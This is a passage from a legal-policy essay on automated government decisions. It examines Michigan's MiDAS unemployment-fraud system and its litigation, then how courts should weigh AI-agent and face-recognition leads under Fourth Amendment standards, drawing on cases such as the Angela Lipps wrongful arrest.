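The flag itself could also rest on assumed weekly earnings. People qualify for unemployment benefits week by week, but employers reported wages by the quarter. The agency asked employers for weekly figures. If an employer did not supply them, MiDAS divided the quarterly total by 13 and assigned the result to every week. This was called income spreading, and Australia's Robodebt scheme later used a similar method. Batchelder gave the example of a woman who collects benefits in January, finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS would treat her as earning $100 a week from the beginning of January, so her benefits would look improper.

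Khadija Cole's case shows how the sums grew. She had collected benefits in the spring of 2014. In February 2015 the agency found that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of the 13 weeks from April 5 to June 28, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government* (December 2020). The calculation was:

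- wages assigned to her: 13 × $733.45 = $9,534.85
- benefits to repay: 13 × $362 = $4,706
- penalty, at four times the benefits: 4 × $4,706 = $18,824

The last two figures add up to $23,530, although the opinion gives the total as $24,530. Interest accrued at 1% a month. The penalty was four times the overpayment if the overpayment was $500 or more, and usually double if it was less. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, called it the highest such penalty in the country. Most states charged 10 to 15%.

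Income spreading would produce identical wages for 13 weeks, but so would a fixed salary. Cole said that she never received the questionnaire or the finding, and that she learned of the debt from a statement mailed in the summer of 2016. According to the log, someone had often signed in to her account. In 2017, during her bankruptcy, she signed a judgment admitting fraud. Her case therefore illustrates the arithmetic of income spreading but does not prove that the finding was false.

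The judge considered it neither fair nor impartial for MiDAS to find fraud "based on nothing but a conflict with prorated earnings". He did not object to using income spreading to decide whom to investigate.

### How often the findings were wrong

News reports and court opinions often repeat that 93% of MiDAS's fraud findings were wrong. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), which summarizes the Sixth Circuit's first ruling in the case, mistakenly attributes the figure to the Michigan Auditor General, as did the ruling itself.

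The unemployment agency did the review and announced that it had finished reviewing 22,427 cases, 93% of which had been overturned (FOX 17, 2016). The Associated Press (2017) reported that 20,965 findings were overturned and 1,462 upheld. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) also dates the review of more than 20,000 computer-decided cases to 2016. The *Cahoo* plaintiffs had cited an Auditor General's report from August 2015, but their lawyer conceded in 2019 that the state had never produced such a report and that their number came from news articles.

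The Auditor General's April 2016 audit of MiDAS criticized how the agency gathered evidence and explained its findings. WDET's *Levin* reported that the Auditor General had also found the computer wrong in more than 90% of the cases that people appealed. This may be how the two figures became confused. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the appeal figure could not be applied to everyone.

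The agency later reviewed the remaining cases and published separate results for findings in which staff had taken part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The computer had resolved 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those. The computer had started the other 22,589 and then referred them to investigators, and the agency reversed 44% of those. Altogether, the agency overturned 43,928 findings, or about 70%, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

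These reversal rates show how many findings the state could support with proper evidence, not how many people were blameless. The agency explained that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Other reversals followed from changes in the rules. Reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to respond. In the May 2017 figures for cases with staff involvement, 72% of reversals came from averaged wages, which the Labor Department had since disallowed, and the agency reversed those findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Treating an honest mistake as fraud is still a serious problem under the second *Mathews* factor, the risk of error, because the person owed the benefits back but not the penalty.

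Human involvement may have reduced errors, but the comparison doesn't show that it halved the error rate. Nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, and the referred cases could have been stronger to begin with. The investigators also worked within the same rules. Since 44% of the findings involving staff were later overturned, they are poor evidence that including a person makes the process reliable.

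The number of automated findings depends on how "automated" is defined. When the agency settled an earlier lawsuit in February 2017, it estimated that about 14.8% of the findings might be what the plaintiffs called auto-adjudicated. Six months later, after a review, it classified 64% as resolved by computer. A police department's figures for how often its AI agents act "without human involvement" could vary as widely, depending on what it counts as involvement.

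### The people inside the chain

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021) describes what agency staff knew. Geskey had run the agency from 2008 to 2011 and later headed its policy group. He testified that he repeatedly recommended against using the logic trees for fraud, because a finding should rest on "competent material and substantial evidence", and that his advice went "unheeded". The record does not establish whether he advised Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, her predecessor, or both.

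Moffett-Massey testified that she shut off the automatic findings in August 2015 because employees had told her that MiDAS was treating matters such as late filing as fraud. On September 4, a Labor Department administrator warned her by email that a fraud finding must follow a complete investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations, and that "the determination may not be made by an automated system". She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal rules. Geskey, who had opposed the logic trees, drafted the agency's defense.

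In November 2015 the department formally found that Michigan had violated the Social Security Act, which sets conditions for federal support of state unemployment programs. It objected, among other things, that Michigan had found intent without an employee assessing it, based overpayments on averaged wages, and sent notices that did not clearly explain the suspicion. The department also said Michigan had to reopen old cases despite a state law against doing so, as WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* reported. An agency spokesman told the station there was "nothing wrong with the system" and blamed employers for supplying inaccurate information. Michigan had made much the same argument about the police database in *Barry*, and the courts rejected it.

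Employees further down the chain had no authority over the results they handled. Debra Singleton led the unit that collected overpayments. MiDAS mailed the monthly demands and started the tax seizures automatically, and her staff mostly spoke to people by phone about payment. Before garnishing wages, they checked whether the person had fallen behind, but not whether the fraud finding was right. Singleton testified that she had no power to stop collection. Her staff told callers who wanted to dispute a finding to hang up and dial customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers. According to Batchelder's dissent, auditors found that more than 90% of calls to the number printed on the notices went unanswered.

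Another unit prepared files so that state lawyers could oppose canceling these debts in bankruptcy. Its manager had no training in assessing fraud and did not know that a computer had made some of the findings. These employees handled cases at several points after a fraud finding, but none had the job of checking whether it was correct.

The automation also brought in money. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the fund holding unemployment penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. Because weak procedure raised revenue here, a state's claim under *Mathews* that it cannot afford better procedure deserves close scrutiny.

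### What the federal courts decided

The first federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, began in April 2015 and asked the state to change its practices. It ended in a settlement that made the practices adopted after August 2015 binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The state also agreed to review past findings. Michigan later outlawed fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

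The plaintiffs in *Cahoo*, filed in March 2017, sought damages from individual officials and contractors. Officials can usually defeat such claims through qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a constitutional right that earlier cases had clearly established.

The Sixth Circuit first ruled in 2019, before anyone had gathered evidence, so it assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true without deciding whether they were. The plaintiffs alleged that the agency had cut off benefits and seized tax refunds with no meaningful process beforehand. The court held that this would violate due process, that cases such as *Goldberg* had clearly established the right to a prior hearing, and that the use of a computer made no difference. It rejected the equal protection claim and held that any Fourth Amendment right was not clearly established in this setting.

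In December 2020 the district court refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had processed. The judge saw "strong evidence" that the system's procedures failed basic due process requirements, but the flaws had affected people differently. Some never received a questionnaire, while others ignored theirs. Income spreading harmed some people but played no part in other cases. Three of the five named plaintiffs also had a separate problem because they had not listed the lawsuit as an asset when they filed for bankruptcy. Individuals could still sue, though few would find it worthwhile.

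The 2021 opinion narrowed the case further. The judge dismissed the claim of one plaintiff, Hyon Pak, who had answered the agency's older questionnaires, which did explain the suspicion. He also dismissed the claims against Singleton and two other managers. He would have let a jury decide whether Moffett-Massey and Geskey were responsible for the questionnaires and notices. He would not have let it decide whether they were responsible for the automatic findings, because Moffett-Massey had ended those findings and Geskey had argued against the rules behind them.

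The two supervisors appealed, and in June 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled two to one in their favor. The evidence now showed that none of the four remaining plaintiffs had been receiving benefits when MiDAS made its finding, so none of them lost a current payment. The state took their refunds or wages, or refused them new benefits, months or years later, after sending questionnaires and notices that offered an appeal. The majority concluded that no earlier case had clearly established that this process was inadequate, and it expressly declined to decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. It also stood by the court's 2019 ruling and wrote that it makes no sense to let a computer program make fraud findings that depend on intent.

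Batchelder disagreed with the majority and thought the deprivation happened with the finding itself, which declared the claimant guilty, disqualified the claimant and fixed the debt. On that reading, the questionnaire was the only process claimants got beforehand. The majority treated the finding as an internal "red flag" until the 30 days had passed.

That description is hard to reconcile with a notice that told people they were disqualified and owed a penalty, though the majority reasonably pointed out that the state could not yet collect.

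### *Bauserman* and the state constitution

Federal civil rights law generally does not allow damages against a state itself, so the *Cahoo* plaintiffs sued individuals and companies. In 2015, Grant Bauserman and other claimants instead sued the agency in Michigan's courts under the state constitution's due process clause. Qualified immunity was not an obstacle to that claim.

The law gave the plaintiffs six months to sue from the event that harmed them, and the state argued that they had missed the deadline. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six months began when the state took a person's property, not when it issued the fraud finding. This saved the claims of people who learned of the finding only when the state took their refunds. The start date was especially important because MiDAS had also searched old claims. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused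 by Michigan's fraud system* quotes the plaintiffs' lawyer, Jennifer Lord, who worried that people with cases going back a decade might have no remedy.

In July 2022 the same court held 4–3 that the plaintiffs could seek money damages for a violation of the state constitution, even though no statute authorized such damages. The court allowed the claim to proceed but did not find the agency liable. The state agreed that October to settle for $20 million, so the case never went to trial.

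*Bauserman* and the 2023 *Cahoo* ruling both date the loss to the seizure of money. That timing preserved the plaintiffs' claims in *Bauserman*, the state case, but helped the officials in *Cahoo*, the federal case, because every notice sent before the seizure counted as prior process.

### The contractors

Two companies remained defendants in *Cahoo* after the supervisors had left the case. FAST Enterprises built and configured MiDAS. CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting firm, advised the agency and managed the project. Both argued that, as private companies, they were not state actors and so could not violate the Constitution. They also argued that the agency had made every decision that hurt anyone.

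The district court rejected the state-actor argument in December 2020 and again in 2021. On causation, it asked whether the harm was a foreseeable result of each company's work. CSG had recommended income spreading and urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". It had also helped write the specification, which required software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". The evidence against FAST was weaker because the agency controlled the logic trees, but FAST had agreed to make the letter templates comply with the law. FAST also argued that it had followed the state's instructions in good faith. The judge replied that "just following orders" does not qualify for this defense, which protects people who relied on the law as it then stood.

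These rulings let a jury hear the claims but did not hold either company liable. The claims were still pending when the Sixth Circuit ruled in 2023.

CSG's advice was mixed. It had recommended a clearer questionnaire, which the agency did not adopt. It had also proposed that MiDAS only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software, which would have given them a reason to agree with it.

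### What carries over to police agents

MiDAS applied the same rules to everyone, so its errors were widespread but easy to find once someone looked. When the Labor Department disallowed income spreading, the agency could identify the affected cases and reverse them in bulk. But an investigative agent chooses its steps case by case. The burglary agent might pick the wrong sedan for a reason that never comes up again, and correcting that error wouldn't help other suspects. To find errors in their cases, someone would have to read the trace of each one.

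MiDAS also adjudicated cases, and its findings took effect unless the person objected. A police agent only recommends an arrest, and an officer or a judge must act on the recommendation. Under the reasoning of the 2023 majority, that recommendation would be even further from a deprivation than a MiDAS finding was. The agent also sends its suspect no questionnaire, so it cannot treat a failure to answer as guilt.

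Other features of the Michigan case apply more directly to AI agents. MiDAS filled a gap in the data with an average, and later steps used that average as fact. An agent that picks one of several matching cars does something similar, and it may leave the others out of its draft warrant application. The officer who receives the result may be in Singleton's position, able to carry out the next step but not to reopen the earlier ones. Reviewers who judge a recommendation by the same rules and data that produced it are likely to repeat its mistakes.

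The liability rulings also apply to AI agents, but with uncertain results. Qualified immunity favors officials who use new technology in settings no court has addressed, and few courts have addressed AI agents. Private companies cannot claim that immunity in the Sixth Circuit, although they can raise a good-faith defense. A vendor that sells the same search tool to many departments is less involved in any one decision than FAST and CSG were, but one that builds agents from a police team's own procedures, as Cellebrite advertises, comes closer to their role.

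## Suspicion: how much a chain of machine findings proves

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and courts read it to require stronger evidence for more serious intrusions. When an AI agent has put a case together, a court has to decide whether the agent's findings were strong enough to justify what the police did next.

### Leads, stops and arrests

Police don't need any particular level of evidence to follow a lead, so an officer may look up a license plate on a hunch. To stop someone briefly and ask questions, the officer needs reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts and sensible inferences from them that suggest the person is involved in a crime. The standard comes from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), in which a Cleveland detective watched two men repeatedly walk past a store window and peer inside.

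An arrest requires probable cause. In *Gerardo Gonzalez v. Ice* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described this as reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a prudent person to believe the suspect committed an offense.

Courts refuse to put a percentage on either standard, and probable cause can exist even if the suspect is more likely innocent than guilty. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men, none of whom would say whose it was. The Supreme Court held that the police had probable cause to arrest one of them. The Court thought the men were probably acting together, so the case doesn't establish that a one-in-three chance is always enough.

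Evidence that points away from a suspect also affects whether suspicion is reasonable. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy ran the plate of a pickup truck, learned that the state had revoked the owner's driver's license, and stopped the truck, assuming the owner was driving. The Supreme Court upheld the stop because the deputy knew of nothing to suggest otherwise. It added that seeing a driver who plainly didn't resemble the owner could have changed the result. An agent that leaves out search results pointing away from the suspect can therefore make a suspicion look stronger than it is.

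### Six steps at 95%

The agent in the burglary example goes through six steps before anyone reviews its work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step is right 95% of the time when the steps before it were right. The chance that all six are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself six times:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.74

About a quarter of the agent's recommendations would contain at least one error, even though a supervisor who tested any single step would find it right 95% of the time. If a person checked every step and caught half of the errors, each step would be right 97.5% of the time and the whole chain about 86% of the time.

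Some errors do no harm, such as a wrong street number that an officer notices at the door. The agent can also find an earlier mistake if it goes back when its results don't fit together. The same calculation applies to a chain of human inferences, like the detective's in *Albright*.

### One face in a million

The face search at step 3 has a further problem, which comes from the number of people it covers. Again with invented numbers, suppose the agent compares the camera still with photographs of one million people, and the software wrongly matches an innocent person once in every 100,000 comparisons. On average, the search will return 10 innocent people:

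1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the burglar's photograph is in the database, and a 95% chance that the software will find him if it is. The chance that the search finds him is then 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. Over many such searches, there would be 0.475 burglars for every 10 innocent people, so the share of candidates who are burglars would be:

0.475 ÷ (10 + 0.475) ≈ 4.5%

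A detective who picked a candidate at random would be wrong more than 95% of the time, even though the software rejects 99,999 of every 100,000 innocent people. If it searched only 1,000 people, and the burglar was as likely to be among them as before, about 98% of the candidates would be burglars.

Real systems usually rank their results, so the top candidate is more likely to be the burglar than a random one. But if the burglar isn't in the database, an innocent person will be at the top of the list.

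### What counts as corroboration

A weak match can still contribute to probable cause if other evidence supports it. Courts have long faced a similar problem with anonymous tips. In 1978, police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing a married couple of selling drugs. It predicted that the wife would drive to Florida and the husband would fly down a few days later and drive the car back with drugs in the trunk. Investigators watched the husband fly to Florida and start driving north the next morning. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the letter alone was not enough for a search warrant, but that the letter and the investigators' observations together were.

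Confirming a harmless detail may add little to suspicion. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a Miami bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found someone who fit the description, searched him and found a gun. The Court unanimously held the search unlawful, because the description showed only that the caller could identify the young man, and the officers had no reason to think the caller knew about a gun. An AI agent that confirms a suspect's name, address and car may likewise have confirmed only his identity.

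Statisticians express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the person is guilty than if he is innocent. They multiply the odds of guilt before the evidence by this ratio to get the odds after it. In the face search, the odds that a candidate is the burglar are 0.475 to 10, or 0.0475 to 1.

Suppose phone records put one candidate's phone next to the house at the time of the burglary. If the burglar's phone would almost certainly be there, but only one innocent candidate in 100 would have a phone there, the ratio is about 100. This evidence is independent of the face match, because looking like the burglar does not make a person more likely to have been near the house.

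Suppose the agent instead runs a second face program on the same blurry still, and that program picks the same man. Every innocent candidate is on the list because he resembles the person in the still, so the second program will match many of them too. If it matches 90% of burglars and 45% of the innocent candidates, the ratio is only 2.

| Evidence | Odds that the candidate is the burglar | Probability |
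|---|---|---|
| Face match alone | 0.0475 to 1 | 4.5% |
| Face match and a second program on the same still | 0.0475 × 2 = 0.095 to 1 | about 9% |
| Face match and independent phone records | 0.0475 × 100 = 4.75 to 1 | about 83% |

A warrant application could describe either addition as a second source that confirmed the match. The judge would need to know where each finding came from to see that one is far stronger than the other.

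The link between the man and the sedan at step 4 shows how hard this can be to judge. If the agent chose the sedan and the face separately and then found that the man and the car's owner shared an address, that would be strong evidence. But the agent might have compared eight possible sedans with ten possible faces until it found a connection. With 80 possible pairs, a shared address would be much weaker evidence. A reviewer would need the trace to tell which of these happened.

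### Angela Lipps

In the spring of 2025, a woman with a fake US Army ID withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from bank accounts in Fargo, North Dakota. Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota, spent more than five months in jail as a result of the investigation. People took every step in the case, but errors passed from one step to the next much as they would in an automated chain.

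The match came from police in neighboring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar crime. They used Clearview AI, which searches more than 60 billion images taken from websites and social media, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that the photograph they searched with came from a fake ID. West Fargo police passed the result to Fargo's detectives, who wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with surveillance photographs of the woman at the bank.

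The police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted the mistake in March 2026 and pointed out that the picture on a fake ID may not show the person carrying it. Even if the software was right that the face on the card looked like Lipps, that did not show she had been at the bank, so a more accurate face search would not have fixed the error.

A Fargo detective then wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle. This was weak corroboration, because the software had picked Lipps for her resemblance to a photograph that the suspect had used. Lipps disputes the resemblance in her complaint, citing differences in build, facial features and tattoos between her and the woman on video, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). FindLaw reported that Zibolski has said police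 had other evidence, which he could not discuss.

Coen (2026), in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*, reproduces the department's timeline:

- **June 2, 2025:** Fargo police sent the case to prosecutors.
- **July 1:** Prosecutors filed charges, and a judge issued a warrant and authorized extradition.
- **July 14:** Officers arrested Lipps in Tennessee.
- **October 30:** She arrived at the jail in Fargo.
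- **December 5:** A prosecutor told a Fargo detective that she was there. Zibolski said this was the first his department knew of it.
- **December 12:** Her lawyer told prosecutors about evidence that might clear her.
- **December 19:** The detective and a prosecutor interviewed her.
- **December 23:** They decided that the evidence no longer clearly showed she was involved.

The new evidence included bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She left jail on Christmas Eve. Part of her detention in Tennessee involved alleged probation violations from an unrelated case, so the face match may not account for all five months. Prosecutors dismissed the charges without prejudice, which means they could file them again.

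Several checks could have prevented this. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* quotes Clearview's own statement that "independent corroboration by trained law enforcement professionals is required". West Fargo's detectives had the same match but charged nobody; according to KSJB, they considered the AI identification insufficient by itself. Fargo's detectives went ahead without contacting Lipps or learning which photograph West Fargo had searched.

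Zibolski at first cited the prosecutor's and the judge's approval as evidence that the system had worked. But Fargo's detectives didn't know that the match came from the ID photograph, so they could not have told the prosecutor or the judge. Even a judge who read the whole application would have had to ask where the match came from to discover the problem.

Extradition offered little protection either. Lipps waived it, but a challenge would probably have failed. Under *Michigan v. Doran* (1978), once a judge in the state that brought the charges has found probable cause, courts in the state holding the suspect may not reconsider that finding. They can check whether the suspect is the person named in the warrant, and Lipps was.

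Lipps sued the city and the detective in federal court in September 2026, seeking $10 million for false arrest and malicious prosecution. She also alleges that the department failed to train its officers to use face recognition. The city denied her allegations and asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently. That request was pending on December 2, when Electric 94.9 published *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

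The judge's warrant will make her claim against the detective harder to win. Officers who obtain a warrant are usually protected unless they misled the judge deliberately or recklessly, or had so little evidence that no reasonable officer would have applied. An honest but careless assumption about a photograph might not be enough to remove that protection. Fargo has since barred its officers from using other departments' face searches.

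### Who has to check a hit

*Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (Ninth Circuit, 2014) began one night in 2009, when a plate reader on a city police car misread a 3 on Denise Green's license plate as a 7 and reported her car as stolen. The plate on the stolen-vehicle list belonged to a gray GMC truck, and Green was driving a burgundy Lexus.

The officers with the plate reader could not read the number in its blurry picture. They radioed in the number the reader had given them, and a dispatcher confirmed that it belonged to a stolen vehicle. This check could not have caught the error because it used the misread number.

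A sergeant then pulled up behind Green and had a chance to read her plate, but he didn't check it against the number from the radio. Officers ordered her out of the car at gunpoint and handcuffed her.

The trial court ruled for the city without a trial. The Ninth Circuit reversed and said that an unconfirmed hit from a plate reader does not by itself create reasonable suspicion. The sergeant had assumed that the other officers had confirmed the number. The court held that a jury could find his assumption unreasonable, partly because the department had no clear rule about who had to check.

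Officers who stop a car because it is on an agent's hotlist should therefore at least compare the plate and the vehicle with the record behind the alert, which takes seconds. An agent's finding that someone's travel looks suspicious is much harder to verify at the roadside, because the officer would need the underlying records and some idea of how many innocent drivers show the same pattern.

### The Oregon testimony on ELITE

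An officer who doesn't know why a system produced a lead cannot check it. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes testimony given in 2025 by a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) deportation officer in an Oregon case. ICE uses a Palantir tool called ELITE, which combines government and commercial data into files on possible deportation targets. ELITE maps where they may live and gives each address a confidence score.

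The officer testified that a raid under review in the case had started with a lead from ELITE. He compared the tool to Google Maps and said it showed how many people were in an area and how likely they were to be there. He did not know what data its recommendations were based on.

ICE could lawfully treat the output as a lead and send officers to watch an area. To stop or arrest someone there, the officers would need facts about that person, and a score for an address provides few. Laperruque does not report how the court ruled. The testimony alone does not show that the raid was unlawful, because officers may have learned more after they arrived.

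Officers don't always have to know the facts themselves. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), police in Kentucky stopped a man because of a flyer from an Ohio police department. The Supreme Court held that they could rely on the flyer if the department that issued it had reasonable suspicion. Applying this rule to ELITE would require the government to produce the evidence behind the score. Without that evidence, the court would have only the software's conclusion. An agent's trace could supply the evidence if it contained the underlying records.

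Laperruque also quotes Representative Bennie Thompson, who said ICE officials had described a match from their face-scanning app, Mobile Fortify, as "definitive". According to Thompson, an officer could ignore a birth certificate if the app indicated the person was not a citizen. That practice would be hard to reconcile with *Glover*, which upheld the deputy's inference only because he had no evidence against it.

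### Detainers from database searches

*Gonzalez* tested whether database searches alone could justify holding someone in jail. It concerned immigration detainers, forms on which ICE asks a local jail to hold a person for up to 48 hours after he would otherwise go free. Gerardo Gonzalez, a US citizen, was in Los Angeles police custody on state charges in December 2012 when an ICE agent searched the agency's databases for him. One record listed his birthplace as Mexico, and the agent found no record that he had entered the country lawfully. ICE concluded it could deport him and issued a detainer, which kept him from posting bail.

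The process was largely automatic. When local police booked someone, a computer sent the person's fingerprints to the FBI and compared them with immigration records. A match triggered a search of ten databases, which produced a short statement of the person's immigration status. A contractor reviewed the statement and made a recommendation, and an ICE officer decided whether to issue a detainer. The California center that handled these cases did not investigate beyond the databases. ICE issued about 600 detainers a month in fiscal 2005 and more than 26,000 a month by the end of fiscal 2011, after the process became automatic.

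After a seven-day trial in 2019, a federal judge found the databases "inaccurate, incomplete, and error-filled" and barred the center from issuing detainers based on database searches alone. The center had issued 12,797 detainers between May 2015 and February 2016. ICE later lifted 771 of them, about 6%, because the people were citizens (42 people) or could not legally be deported for other reasons. The two sides disagreed about the true error rate, and the count would miss any mistakes ICE never discovered.

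In 2020 the Ninth Circuit canceled the order and sent the claim back for three reasons:

- The judge had assessed only six of the sixteen databases that he identified.
- He had assumed that a database is unreliable for this purpose unless someone designed it to show that a person is deportable.
- He had not determined how often the databases as a whole led to wrongful detainers.

The Ninth Circuit considered the last error the most fundamental. One database could make up for gaps in another, so faults in individual databases did not prove that the combined results were unreliable. ILRC (2021) points out that the court did not find the combined results reliable either.

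An agent's six steps raise the same issue. Findings from several databases can expose each other's errors if the data comes from separate sources. If four databases copied the same mistaken birthplace, their agreement would add almost no evidence. The ruling also shows why someone challenging an agent would need a record of its results across many cases, not just one example of a bad step.

Gonzalez won on a separate issue. The Ninth Circuit held that *Gerstein* also applies to immigration detainers, so a neutral official, who need not be a judge, must promptly review the finding of probable cause.

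The parties settled in November 2024, subject to court approval. Under the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), an ICE officer must write a statement for each covered detainer listing the sources behind the finding of probable cause. The officer must also send all database search results, including any the officer did not rely on, to a reviewer who works outside ICE. The reviewer usually has 48 hours. If the reviewer disagrees or runs out of time, ICE generally has to cancel the detainer, although the Secretary of Homeland Security can overrule a disagreement.

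The agreement also limits what ICE may infer from databases alone. If the databases conflict about whether someone was born in the United States, an officer must interview the person or read the full immigration file before issuing a detainer. And ICE may not treat a foreign birthplace and missing records as enough for probable cause, the reasoning that put Gonzalez on the list. Police departments could adopt similar rules for AI agents, since an agent can easily save the results it rejected along with the ones it used.

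### When the evidence stays in

If police violate the Fourth Amendment, a criminal court can exclude the evidence they found. The Supreme Court treats this exclusionary rule as a way to deter police misconduct, so it often admits evidence when the mistake came from a database.

In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), a Phoenix officer stopped Isaac Evans for a traffic violation, and the patrol car's computer showed a warrant for his arrest. The officer arrested him and found marijuana. A court had canceled the warrant 17 days earlier, but it was still in the computer, apparently because court staff had made a mistake. The Supreme Court allowed the marijuana as evidence, reasoning that the officer had acted reasonably and that excluding it would not deter court clerks, who had no stake in the prosecution.

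In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the mistake came from law enforcement. An Alabama investigator asked a neighboring county whether it had a warrant for Bennie Dean Herring. A clerk in the sheriff's office found one in the computer, and officers arrested him and found methamphetamine and a pistol. The neighboring county had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier. The Court voted five to four to admit the evidence because the mistake was isolated negligence indirectly connected to the arrest. Under the ruling, courts can still exclude evidence after deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, and in some cases after recurring or systemic negligence.

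The reasoning in *Evans* fits AI agents poorly. A police department chooses the agent, sets its limits and decides how much to test it, so the threat of losing evidence could change what the department does.

*Herring* is closer. A prosecutor could call the choice of the wrong sedan an isolated error that no officer had reason to expect. The defense could answer that the department had bought the tool without testing it, or knew that it often chose the wrong car. To prove that, the defense would need error rates the department may never have collected.

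An agent's mistake also differs from a bad warrant record because the agent may have accurate plate reads and still draw a bad conclusion about which car was involved. The officers in *Evans* and *Herring* drew a sensible conclusion from a false fact they had been given. When an officer draws a bad conclusion without a warrant, courts ask whether the facts supported it. If courts treated an agent's conclusion as a database record, police could gain protection by handing their judgment to software. Courts would do better to examine the facts behind the conclusion, as they would if a detective had reached it.

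This would matter less if police obtained a warrant. Under *United States v. Leon* (1984), courts usually admit evidence that officers found while reasonably relying on a judge's warrant, even if the judge should not have issued the warrant. The exclusionary rule also does not help innocent people like Lipps, because there is no evidence to exclude.

### What machines can add

Police have good reasons to use these tools. The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* describes Longeye, which analyzes evidence that investigators upload. An Oklahoma City detective who used to spend about 20 hours a week listening to murder suspects' jail calls now spends less than five. Another investigator used Longeye to translate ten phone calls and found a confession in a child rape case. Oklahoma's prison system says Longeye helped staff find plans for an assault in data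 from a seized phone, and that officers prevented the attack.

These are users' accounts of successes, and most cases involving Longeye have not yet reached a verdict. But in each example, people could check the finding against the original recording or phone data. A score that showed only how suspicious someone seemed would be harder to check.

Software can also help the defense. Marc Caudel, an investigator who works with public defenders and innocence organizations, is testing Longeye and similar tools on the large evidence files that prosecutors hand over. If someone instructed it to, an agent could look for evidence that clears a suspect as readily as evidence against him, at little extra cost.

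Consistency is another possible advantage. Fargo and West Fargo reached opposite decisions about the same match. Software that required independent evidence before recommending an arrest would apply that rule in both cities. But it would apply a bad rule just as consistently, as MiDAS did.

Critics should also compare agents with investigators who work without AI. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to most of the wrongful convictions that DNA testing has exposed in the United States. Those cases include only convictions that were later overturned, so they do not show how often detectives name the wrong person, and there is no good overall error rate for investigators working without AI. An agent with a known error rate of 5% could be an improvement, but it could also run many more searches than a detective and so produce more false suspects in total.

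Departments could give detectives and AI agents the same closed cases, with the outcomes hidden, and count how often each named the wrong person or missed evidence that cleared someone. The test should include cases in which the culprit is not in any database, because a system that always returns a name will be wrong in all of them.

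## Notice: what people must be told, and when

A police department that has measured how often its AI agent is wrong still has to decide what to tell the people the agent names. The basic US rule on notice comes from *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950). A New York bank had pooled 113 trusts into one fund and asked a court to approve its accounts, which would end the beneficiaries' right to sue over its management. The bank announced the proceeding only in a newspaper. The Supreme Court held that notice must be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances" to inform affected people and let them object. A newspaper notice was enough for beneficiaries the bank could not find, but the bank had to write to those whose addresses it knew.

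The government's attempt to give notice does not have to succeed. In *Dusenbery v. United States* (2002), the FBI had mailed notice of a forfeiture to a prisoner at his prison, and the Court found this adequate without proof that he ever saw the letter. The Court also held that *Mullane*, not the *Mathews* balancing test, determines whether the method of notice is adequate.

A letter can reach the right person and still be useless. A notice has to cover four things:

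- **The decision:** what the government has decided, and about whom.
- **The facts:** what it believes about the person.
- **The method:** how it got from those facts to the decision.
- **The answer:** how to respond, to whom and by when.

Michigan's fugitive felon letters gave the decision but left out the warrant behind it. In its MiDAS questionnaires, the state asked people to respond without explaining what it suspected.

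### Idaho's disability budgets

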